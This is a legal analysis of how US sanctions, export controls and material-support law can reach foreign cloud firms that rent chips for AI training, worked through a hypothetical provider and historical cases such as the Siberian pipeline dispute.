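# How far sanctions and material-support law can reach foreign compute providers

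## What it means to reach a data center abroad

Developers of artificial intelligence train and run their models on computing power, or "compute", which comes from thousands of specialized chips working together in data centers. Many developers own few or no chips and rent compute from a compute provider, a firm that owns or runs data centers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes cloud computing as a service that spares the user from maintaining local infrastructure. The customer may be in one country, the chips in a second and their owners in a third.

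A government that wants to stop a training run can order its own residents to stop, but it has a harder time stopping foreigners who work for a foreign firm in a data center abroad. It can still write a law that covers them, threaten to cut them off from its banks and technology, or arrest them if they enter its territory. The United States has gone furthest with all of these, so most of the law on the subject is American.

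### Who supplies computing power

The four leading American designers of AI chips, also called accelerators, are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. They mostly leave the manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on its own suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and that only three firms (two South Korean, one American) make the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

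A server maker then mounts the chips in racks with power supplies and networking gear. The racks go to a data center owner, who provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud firm, which may be the data center's owner or a tenant, rents the machines to the customer, in this case an AI developer. Google fills nearly all of these roles, while a small foreign cloud firm fills one or two.

The chip designer is usually in the United States and the factory usually abroad. Everything after the factory may also be abroad, and may be hard to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. It thinks that "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud firms that concentrate on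 AI, are probably the most important owners after the tech giants. Foreign neoclouds pose the greatest legal difficulty. An American court can reach an American giant's executives and assets in the United States wherever its servers are, but a foreign neocloud may have neither there.

Regulators are also drawn to compute providers because a provider can shut off rented access at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it is sold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) stressed this advantage when it proposed that American providers check their customers and report the risky ones. But getting a provider abroad to act takes either the host government's help or some form of pressure from outside.

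### Making law, trying cases and making arrests

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to apply its law to particular people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of its courts to hear a case against a particular defendant. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to arrest, search, seize or collect, and it normally stops at the border. A state can therefore have jurisdiction to prescribe without jurisdiction to enforce. For example, Congress can make a foreigner's business deal a crime, but an American agent still may not enter the foreign data center to arrest him.

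An investigation inside another country requires the acquiescence, consent or, preferably, help of the local authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016). A shorter version, *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law: An Abbreviated Sketch*, notes that there are few recent cases and takes this as a sign of obstacles to investigating and prosecuting abroad.

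International law asks a state to have some ground for prescribing. The usual list of grounds goes back to a Harvard Law School study of 1935, which sorted the claims that states were then making into five principles:

- Territory. A state may punish crimes that people commit wholly or partly on its soil. Courts also put under this heading conduct elsewhere that has an impact inside the country, the so-called effects ground.
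- Nationality. A state may punish its own citizens for what they do abroad, so an American engineer in a foreign data center remains subject to American law.
- Nationality of the victim. A state may punish crimes against its citizens abroad. American courts have mostly relied on this ground together with another.
- Protection of the state. A state may punish acts abroad against its "security, territorial integrity or political independence". American courts have stretched this to cover lies told overseas to immigration officials and conduct that Congress has labeled a threat to national security.
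- Universal crimes. Any state may punish a few offenses that all states condemn, wherever it finds the offender. Piracy is the settled example.

When a foreign firm rents chips on foreign soil to a foreign customer, nothing has happened on American territory, no defendant is American, and there is no victim yet. The remaining grounds for American jurisdiction are effects within the country and protection of national security. Both can be stretched, since a dangerous model could do harm anywhere and a legislature can call almost anything a threat to national security. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of the law, tried to limit such claims in its Third Restatement of foreign relations law with a reasonableness test that weighs the interests of the states concerned.

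In American courts, international law "supports, rather than dictates" the outcome, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress may pass laws that exceed the limits of international law, but judges assume that it did not mean to. Judges also apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which a statute covers only domestic conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

### Charges, civil penalties and designations

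When people say a firm was "hit with sanctions", they can mean at least three things. The first is a criminal charge, which prosecutors must prove in court beyond reasonable doubt, usually including what the defendant knew or intended. A conviction can mean prison. The second is a civil penalty, a fine that an agency can impose on weaker proof, often without showing that the firm meant to break the rules. The third is a designation, which officially lists a person or group and freezes their assets or bars dealings with them. Officials can designate someone who has broken no law.

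A foreign cloud provider could lose its supply of chips even if it has a perfect defense in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, warned foreign cloud firms of two risks in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Those that violate its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), may face civil or criminal enforcement. BIS may also put foreign parties that act against American security interests, for example by training certain models with military uses for Chinese companies, on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send controlled goods without a license. It may do so "even where no violation of the EAR occurs".

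Three bodies of American law matter most. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Willful violations are a crime.

BIS regulates exports of civilian and dual-use goods and technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR still apply to a controlled item after it leaves the United States, so its foreign owner may need a U.S. license to send it to another country or even to change its user or use within the same country (an "in-country transfer").

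Section 2339B of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to give material support (money, goods or services) to a group that the American government has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. Section 2339A covers support for terrorist crimes, whether or not a designated group is involved.

Congress wrote none of these laws with AI training in mind. Export controls have come closest to addressing it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, traces the controls from the chip restrictions of October 2022 to the first enforcement against access to a running model. In November 2026, BIS then issued a rule regulating remote access to chips, which it said was aimed at arrangements "involving data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026).

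Sanctions are also either primary or secondary. Primary sanctions are prohibitions that bind a state's own people, territory and goods, with penalties for breach. For example, a bank in New York may not handle a payment for a listed developer. Secondary sanctions are threats to cut foreigners off from a state's market or banks for dealings that have no link to that state. A cloud firm that receives such a threat from the United States has broken no American prohibition, but it has to choose between one customer and access to the American financial system, and most firms would readily give up the customer.

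Governments often find a listing more convenient than a trial. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, urges the US government to act against Chinese laboratories that extract the abilities of American models. The authorities it names include the Entity List, a new sanctions order under IEEPA and two lists of Chinese companies with military ties, all of which work by listing.

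### Why designers of AI agreements look to these laws

Several groups have drafted international agreements to halt or limit the most dangerous AI development. One of the most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Each member would enforce the ban on everyone "within its jurisdiction". No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

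The draft forbids member states to assist prohibited research by funding it, hosting it or providing controlled chips for it. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Members would also have to pass penalties severe enough to deter "domestic researchers and organizations". Because that requirement is limited to domestic actors, it would not cover a provider in a country that never joined, and the only criminal law available against that provider would be another state's.

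Scher and colleagues rely first on export controls against outsiders, then on trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If those fail, the draft permits sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and, at the extreme, military strikes on data centers. Sanctions and criminal law appeal to people who take the danger seriously largely because they are the strongest measures available before the use of force. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues also suggest that members explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which would move it closer to the universal crimes.

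Other proposals use some of the same tools. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found export controls on AI chips in three, customer checks by compute providers in two, the use of financial intelligence in two, and limits on cloud access for non-members in one. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions", which are most of the problem when the provider is abroad.

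Compute providers also resemble banks from a regulator's point of view. There are few large ones, they know who pays them, and they can cut off a customer. The United Nations brief makes this comparison explicitly, citing the identity checks that banks must carry out to prevent money laundering. A developer may hide behind shell companies or a friendly government, but its provider has a building, a bank account and a continuing need for new chips, each of which gives another state a way to pressure it.

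### The example

Suppose the United States wants to stop a developer's training run. The developer is renting 2,000 accelerators, each as fast as Nvidia's H100 chip, from a cloud firm called Tarn. Tarn runs its data center in a country that is neither the United States nor the developer's home, and all of Tarn's owners and employees are citizens of that country.

This is a modest cluster by current standards, but large enough to matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Tarn's customer has 125 times as many and would get there in about six days. An indictment would take longer than that, so criminal law works against a run of this size mainly by deterring the provider. Satellites could not be relied on to find the building either, since they reliably pick out data centers only from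 about 10,000 H100s upward, by the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use. American officials would more likely hear of Tarn's contract from a bank, a supplier or an informant.

Export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The November rule begins to apply at a total of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tarn's 2,000 chips come to about 31.6 million, well above that threshold.

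Four facts about the contract can change, and each brings different law into play.

| Fact | Versions | What it may bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Dollars, or local currency | Dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through accounts at banks in the United States, which gives American sanctions law a possible foothold |
| Chips | Dependent on American technology, or free of it | The EAR can follow American technology into foreign-made goods |
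| Developer | Under American sanctions, headquartered in a D:5 country, or a designated terrorist group | IEEPA, the EAR and section 2339B respectively |
| Managers | They travel, or they stay at home | Arrest in the United States or in a country willing to hand them over |

A D:5 country is one under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The developer's headquarters matter because the export rules don't depend only on where a company operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company that is headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company itself is located elsewhere.

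The managers' travel doesn't affect whether Tarn broke the law, with one exception. The Congressional Research Service notes that American jurisdiction over certain crimes defined by treaty depends on the offender later being "found in the United States", so a manager who changes planes in Miami may meet that requirement.

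## The case for wide reach, as American prosecutors and regulators make it

American officials who want to reach a firm like Tarn start with whether it uses American technology or banks. Its chips may come from an American designer, and its fees may pass through an American bank. The officials argue that a state may attach conditions to its own goods, technology and banks, and that a foreigner who uses them accepts those conditions. They therefore give little weight to where Tarn's data center is or who owns it.

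The fullest official statement of the view is the *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), which the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice addressed to companies outside the United States. On export controls, the departments write that "the law follows the goods". They claim less reach for sanctions, which Americans must comply with in full, while foreigners face a shorter list of prohibitions, chiefly against evading sanctions and causing Americans to violate them. The note imposes no new legal obligations, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It is evidence of how the officials who bring the cases read existing law.

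The best practical argument for wide reach is that it prevents evasion. An exporter barred from shipping to Iran could ship to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and ask it to forward the goods. If American law applied only as far as the first foreign port, exporters could get around the embargo by paying for one more shipment. Prosecutors and regulators therefore treat the whole journey as a shipment to Iran, for which both the exporter and the distributor could be liable. They apply the same reasoning to controlled items that a foreign firm already holds in its warehouse.

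Another argument is that wide reach is fairer to firms that obey the rules. When BIS extended its controls to some foreign-made goods bound for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, the disk-drive maker Seagate kept selling to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped, and became Huawei's only supplier of hard disks. In 2023 Seagate's American and Singaporean companies agreed to pay $300 million. Cloud firms would face the same temptation, since a provider that turns away a forbidden developer loses the contract to one that doesn't.

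Officials have pressed the view harder since 2024. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department jointly confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, after an inquiry into possible export violations. The Department of Justice also said that seventeen defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. A week later a jury in New York convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of offenses including violating sanctions on Iran, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026).

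### What the statutes forbid

The sanctions argument depends on one sentence of IEEPA, in the U.S. Code's *§1705. Penalties* (2023), which makes it unlawful to "violate, attempt to violate, conspire to violate, or cause a violation of" any order or regulation issued under the act. The section covered only violations and attempts until 2007, when Congress added conspiring and causing. Adding "cause" did more to expose foreigners to liability than adding "conspire".

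Most sanctions rules bind Americans, so a foreigner usually becomes liable through an American's act. Suppose a rule forbids an American exporter to supply Iran, and a foreign buyer hides that the goods are going there. If the exporter ships them, the exporter has broken the rule and the buyer has caused the violation. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice say that a foreigner may not cause an American to violate sanctions "wittingly or unwittingly". The phrase refers to the American, who may be innocent.

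Alfa Laval Middle East, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, conspired with firms in Dubai and Iran to buy storage-tank cleaning equipment from an American company, and the export papers falsely named the Dubai firm as the final user. Alfa Laval Middle East settled two apparent violations for $415,695. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a closer parallel to a cloud firm, because it ran a platform on which other people traded. It knew that its system would match American users with users in Iran, and it did not stop the trades, which came to nearly $900 million over four years. Binance pleaded guilty to sanctions and other offenses.

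The penalty depends heavily on the defendant's state of mind. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty on someone who had no reason to know that the transaction was prohibited. The maximum under IEEPA is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If Tarn charged $2 per chip-hour, thirty days of its 2,000 chips would cost $2.88 million, and the penalty for that single payment could reach $5.76 million. A criminal conviction requires that the defendant acted willfully, which generally means he knew his conduct was unlawful. It can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

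Export law reaches foreigners more directly. In the Export Control Reform Act, part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), Congress told the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", so no American needs to take part. The act's list of offenses is also longer than IEEPA's. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, nobody may "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a prohibited act. "Permit" and "approve" could cover a manager whose only role is to authorize a transfer of chips.

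But the act covers foreigners only in their dealings with items under American jurisdiction. A companion clause controls activities, such as work on missiles or for foreign military intelligence services, but Congress applied it only to United States persons. Prosecutors can therefore use the act against Tarn for what it does with its chips only if those chips are under American jurisdiction, however dangerous the customer's project is.

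BIS has been testing how broadly it can read the text. In June 2026 it issued a directive that applied export controls to Anthropic's AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned that, if BIS believes existing law lets it regulate remote access, it could claim power over much foreign activity that export controls have not historically covered. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeds the government's statutory authority.

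### The presumption against extraterritoriality

Courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States, even when a statute is broadly worded. The Supreme Court developed the modern version of this presumption in three decisions, which the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) traces.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the plaintiffs alleged a securities fraud in which the false statements came from Florida and the share transaction took place in Australia. The Court found no clear sign that the statute applied abroad. It then held that the statute's "focus", meaning what it was mainly about, was the transaction. Because the transaction took place in Australia, the statute did not apply, regardless of what had happened in Florida.

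In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court turned this reasoning into two steps. A court first asks whether the statute gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad. If it does, the court applies it as far as Congress provided. The court considers the statute's focus only if there is no such indication, and then asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The indication need not be express. The Supreme Court found one in the structure of the federal racketeering law, which incorporates other crimes, some of which expressly apply abroad.

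The third decision, *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), made the second step stricter. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks, mostly for sales abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside. Five justices held that trademark law covers only infringing use inside the United States. Confusion among American consumers was not enough if the infringing use took place elsewhere.

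Export controls pass the first step easily. The act defines a reexport to include a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as one that takes place entirely inside a foreign country. These provisions would be almost pointless if they stopped at the American border. Courts still confine a statute that applies abroad to its terms, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so export controls still cover only items.

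IEEPA is harder for the government. Its penalty section applies to "a person" and does not mention location. Prosecutors can argue from *RJR Nabisco* that causing a violation and conspiring to commit one always depend on some other rule, and so extend as far as that rule does. This helps where the underlying sanctions expressly bind foreigners, as some do for foreign holders of American goods. Where the sanctions bind only Americans, prosecutors need the second step of the *RJR Nabisco* test. They can argue that the conduct that matters is the violation itself, which happens in the United States when an American bank or exporter does what the sanctions forbid there.

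The wire fraud statute doesn't expressly apply abroad either, but appeals courts have upheld its use against schemes that began overseas and sent communications through American wires. They treated the use of those wires as the conduct that mattered. The rulings that the Congressional Research Service cites date from 2020 and 2022, before *Abitron*, and a foreign defendant would now argue that his own conduct took place abroad. Prosecutors probably still have the better argument, since Congress made it an offense to cause a violation and the violation is in the United States. But the argument depends on a prohibited American act, and there is none if Tarn rents to a sanctioned developer, takes payment in local currency and involves no American.

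### Crimes against the government and conspiracies

Prosecutors once had an easier way to overcome the presumption. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of Americans who had defrauded their own government in Brazil. It reasoned that some crimes against the government are "not logically dependent on their locality", so Congress need not say explicitly that the law applies abroad. The Court left open the case of a British co-defendant who was still at large. Lower courts later extended this reasoning to foreigners and to smuggling laws, a category that might include export offenses.

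*Bowman* is now weak support. In *RJR Nabisco* the Court refused to guess what Congress would have wanted, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that the justices still consider *Bowman* good law. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington held that even the statute against killing federal officers did not apply abroad, because Congress had not said that it did. Congress then amended the statute. If a crime so plainly aimed at the government needed an amendment to be covered abroad, an ordinary cloud contract probably needs one too. Lying to American investigators would come closer to the *Bowman* exception. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. If Tarn's managers deceived agents during a similar visit, they would be obstructing the American government directly.

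Conspiracy charges give prosecutors a stronger basis for reaching foreigners. In older cases that the Congressional Research Service describes, a foreigner who joined a conspiracy to break American law inside the United States could be guilty even if he had never entered the country. After *RJR Nabisco*, a conspiracy charge still extends no further than the crime the conspirators planned, so prosecutors cannot use it to reach a plan to act only abroad if the underlying statute applies only within the United States.

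Recent indictments allege schemes that involve foreigners and either Americans or American goods. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes charges against an American citizen and two others over a plan to divert American-assembled servers to China. In an earlier case, prosecutors charged three Latvians, a Ukrainian living in Estonia and two Baltic companies with trying to smuggle an American precision grinding machine to Russia. A Latvian company was to pose as the buyer. American authorities intercepted the machine in Latvia, and two of the defendants pleaded guilty.

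Prosecutors could charge Tarn whether or not the American reseller is complicit. If Tarn and the reseller agree to disguise who will use the chips, Tarn could be charged with conspiracy. If Tarn deceives the reseller, they have no unlawful agreement, so prosecutors would charge Tarn with causing the violation or with conspiring with its customer to cause it.

Much of this law has developed through settlements and plea deals. The civil cases against foreign firms in the 2024 note ended in settlements, and Binance pleaded guilty. A settlement shows that a firm preferred paying to fighting, which is weak evidence of what a judge would have decided. Huawei's conviction after a three-month trial is stronger evidence, but still limited, because a jury decides what the defendant did and leaves the reach of the statute to judges.

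### Whether Tarn accepted the conditions

The argument that a buyer has accepted American conditions is strongest when the firm knows what it is buying. Suppose Tarn orders H100s from an authorized seller, signs a statement about who will use them and promises not to pass them on without a license. It got the chips by agreeing to those terms, so it has little ground to object when the United States enforces them.

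Suppose Tarn bought the chips second-hand from a broker in a third country who said nothing about licenses, and Tarn made no promises to anyone. Officials can still argue that the restriction applies, but only by treating it as attached to the chips themselves, much as a mortgage stays attached to a house after a sale. The statute takes this approach. Congress told the president to apply the controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", whether it results from a contract or a voluntary decision.

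It is fair to put such a burden on a buyer who can find out about it. Finding out is easy for an H100, a famous American product under well-known controls, but much harder for foreign-made goods that fall under American rules because of the technology behind them. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch sold about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without the required licenses. According to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), Bosch's compliance staff had wrongly concluded that the rule covered only physical goods and had failed to act on warnings from other companies. Barnes & Thornburg's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination* reports that the Justice Department called the staff "ill-equipped" to advise on the rule. A small cloud firm would probably be no better at applying it.

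The Bosch case also shows that the conditions can change after a firm has committed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Robert Bosch GmbH Final Order* (2026) describes the rule of May 2020 as "expanding" American jurisdiction to certain foreign-produced goods. A manufacturer that had chosen its tools before then could not have agreed to the rule. Officials can answer that Bosch's unlicensed sales began in September 2020, when the rule was public, and that the company was free to stop selling to Huawei. This is a good answer for future sales, but it is less convincing for a provider whose data center is already full of the chips in question. BIS has shown some restraint here. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*, it said in May 2026 that, "until further notice", its new guidance did not require data centers to stop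 using advanced chips they may have received without a valid license.

Payment raises a similar difficulty. A provider that demands dollars and understands how dollar payments work has chosen to depend on American banks. But Tarn might bill in its own currency while the customer's bank, for its own convenience, converts the money through dollars in New York. Most of the conduct that the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice condemn involves a choice, such as hiding a sanctioned party, misleading an exporter or routing a payment through the United States. But they also held Toll, an Australian freight company, responsible for payments it had merely received through American banks, after finding that it had been reckless about its controls.

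In a criminal case, the requirement of willfulness provides much of the protection that consent was supposed to provide. A firm should be convicted if it knew about the chips' history or the payment's route and went ahead, but not if it honestly did not know. That protects Tarn's managers from prison, but it does not protect Tarn from civil penalties. Bosch maintained that its errors were unintentional, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute under a policy that rewards companies for reporting themselves. Bosch still gave up $11.4 million and paid BIS another $36.2 million.

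Consent also explains some punishments better than others. If a buyer breaks the conditions of a sale, the natural response is to stop selling to him. BIS can do this with a temporary denial order, which bars a firm from receiving American exports or taking part in reexports of controlled goods. It issued one in 2023 against a network of Dutch and Greek defense companies that it accused of buying for Russian intelligence. Consent is a weaker basis for imprisoning a foreigner for what he did in his own country. His acceptance of American terms may make the punishment less unfair to him, but he cannot consent on behalf of the country where he lives, which has accepted no terms.

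## The case that a state needs a genuine connection to the conduct

Critics of wide reach point out that Tarn's country never agreed to American export rules. In their view, jurisdiction divides authority among states, and private buyers and sellers cannot change that division by contract. A state may make law for foreigners abroad only if it has a genuine connection to their conduct, and the critics doubt that the American origin of a chip, or of the tools that made it, is enough. They are objecting to jurisdiction to prescribe, so if they are right, the United States exceeds its authority by writing the rule, even if it never arrests anyone.

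### From the *Lotus* to the genuine-connection test

Both sides cite the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The *Lotus*, a French steamer, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and sunk it, and eight people had died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split evenly, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court wrote that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to people and acts abroad, and that courts should not presume restrictions on a state's independence.

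That passage helps the United States, since no treaty forbids states from regulating foreign cloud contracts. Critics answer that the passage is much broader than the facts of the case. The judges treated the Turkish ship like Turkish territory, and the officer's mistake took effect there, so Turkey had a connection that most lawyers would accept today. Many states also disliked the result, and in the High Seas Convention of 1958 they agreed that only the ship's flag state or the officer's home state may prosecute after such a collision.

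Most international lawyers now accept France's argument that a state must identify a rule of international law permitting it to extend its own law abroad. Even Voetelink (2023), who defends the American controls, accepts that a state needs such a rule in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*.

The American Law Institute took a similar position in its Fourth Restatement of foreign relations law (2018). Section 407 lets a state prescribe law if there is a "genuine connection between the subject of the regulation and the state ...". The connection is usually a familiar ground, such as territory or nationality, but the list is open, as Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*. States could come to accept a new kind of connection if enough of them used it and believed it lawful, which is how customary international law changes. An American official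 could therefore answer critics who say that the origin of technology is not a recognized connection by arguing that it is becoming one.

The Fourth Restatement also rejected a rule that would have helped the critics. It found too little state practice to treat the Third's reasonableness test, which weighs states' interests, as a rule of international law, and kept it only as a way of interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert, who had hoped the rule would take hold, agrees; he had found only two decisions that supported it, one German and one American. So Tarn's government would have to show that the American connection is too weak to count at all. Showing that it has more at stake in the data center than the United States does would not be enough.

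Ryngaert thinks that broader principles can restore some of the lost protection. One is non-intervention, which bars a state from coercing another in matters that each is free to decide for itself. The German cartel office relied on this principle in 1982 to limit its own control over mergers between foreign companies. But the principle offers much less protection in matters of trade. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo against Nicaragua did not violate it. Critics therefore have to argue that giving orders to another country's companies is different from refusing to trade. European governments made that argument in 1982, in the dispute most similar to the present one.

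### The Siberian pipeline

The Soviet Union planned a pipeline of about 3,000 miles to carry natural gas to Western Europe by 1984. It was relying partly on European equipment that used American designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982). The Reagan administration feared that gas sales would pay for Soviet purchases of Western technology. It also wanted Europe to depend less on Soviet gas and offered American coal and help with nuclear power instead, according to another Congressional Research Service brief (1982).

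After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to companies abroad. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), a formal protest from the forerunner of the European Union, described three kinds of order:

- Anyone abroad who held American oil and gas machinery, or parts for it, needed American permission to re-export it.
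- Foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled needed permission to send such equipment to the Soviet Union, even if they had made it entirely from European parts and technology.
- Independent foreign companies needed permission to send products based on American technical data if, for example, they had agreed in a license to follow American export rules or were paying royalties to an American firm.

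The royalty condition applied no matter when the data had left the United States. A British manufacturer that had licensed an American turbine design years earlier, and had since signed a contract with Moscow, became subject to a restriction that had not existed when it made either agreement.

The European Communities rejected each possible ground for American jurisdiction. Territory did not provide one, because the conduct was in Europe. Nationality did not either, because the International Court of Justice had held in 1970 that a company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, which makes a French subsidiary of a Texan company French. The only remaining theory was that the equipment was permanently American. The Communities replied, "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", and cited courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that had refused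 to let American jurisdiction follow American goods after unloading.

The Communities also rejected the argument from consent. Many European licensees had signed clauses promising to obey American export rules. The Communities said that such a clause could not create jurisdiction, and that a company could not sign away its own government's right to object. They wrote that "private agreements should not be used in this way as instruments of foreign policy". If that is right, the statement Tarn signed when it bought its H100s may support a claim for breach of contract, but it gives the United States no authority over what happens in Tarn's country.

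The United States had issued the rules under its power to control exports for foreign policy reasons, rather than its separate national security power. The European Communities could therefore argue that the United States itself was not claiming to protect its security. They added that a sale to Siberia had no direct and substantial effect inside the United States, and that American law penalized American companies for joining other countries' boycotts. The United States had thus objected when foreign governments tried to recruit its companies in the same way.

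European governments protested the American embargo and acted against it. In Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, a trade minister reports that he conveyed Britain's "strong objection" in Washington and told the American commerce secretary about a British order made on 30 June to counter the embargo. The Spectator (1982) reported that by early August Britain had joined other European governments in telling companies to honor their Soviet contracts. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, to deliver its compressors. The company had to break either French law or American rules, and it obeyed France, which could send officials to its factory. When the first compressors left port, the Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology.

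One of these conflicts reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell seismic equipment to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver because of the American embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the court in The Hague considered whether nationality, the protection of American security or effects inside the United States could justify applying the embargo to Sensor. It rejected all three grounds and ordered Sensor to deliver. Sensor was Dutch, and a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States confirmed that each would treat companies formed under the other's law as the other's companies. Foreign policy was not the kind of vital interest that the protective ground covers. The judge also could not see how a foreign exporter's sale of goods from outside the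 United States would have direct and unlawful effects there.

*Sensor* is a less useful precedent for Tarn than its fame suggests. A single first-instance judge decided it quickly, and the American claim rested on the seller's American ownership. Tarn has no American owner, but its chips are American-designed, and the judge's remark about goods from outside the United States leaves room to treat such chips differently. The decision is strong support for rejecting control based on ownership, but is much less relevant to control based on technology.

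Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, after the United States and its allies reached an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union. Voetelink calls the European challenge successful. It did succeed as diplomacy, but it is weaker as evidence of the law because the United States withdrew the controls as part of a bargain and did not concede that they were illegal. A narrower 1959 rule on foreign-made products of sensitive American technology also survived, and the much wider rules of the 2020s grew out of it.

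### Whether the origin of technology is a connection

William Dodge, an American law professor who filed an affidavit against the United States in the Canadian extradition case of a Huawei executive, accepts most of the chip controls that the United States adopted in October 2022 (Dodge, 2023, *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*). Limits on shipping chips from American soil and listings that stop American exports to named Chinese companies rest on territory. A ban on American engineers helping Chinese chip factories rests on nationality. Dodge objects to the foreign direct product rules (FDPR), which extend American control to some goods made abroad with American technology or tools. He argues that none of the traditional grounds for jurisdiction supports these rules, and that it is "not clear" that the origin of technology counts as a genuine connection.

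Voetelink agrees with the European position of 1982 that an object cannot have a nationality. He defends the rules under the protective principle, as measures against threats to American security. He thinks this works well for Huawei, because the American fear was that its equipment would let the Chinese government spy on telephone networks, and states have long punished espionage committed abroad. He finds AI a harder case, because developing it with advanced chips is a "far cry" from spying or forging currency. He still thinks the principle may cover it, partly because China has a policy of turning civilian technology to military use. But he warns that a state could abuse the principle by defining its security too broadly, and he asks the United States to explain its reasons better.

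The two sides are partly working from different definitions of the protective ground. In 1982 the European Communities used the Second Restatement's definition, which limited it to acts "generally recognized as crimes by States with reasonably developed legal systems". Espionage and counterfeiting meet that test, but renting out computing power doesn't, because it is an ordinary business nearly everywhere. Voetelink requires only that a vital interest of the state be at risk, and he says the list of vital interests is not closed.

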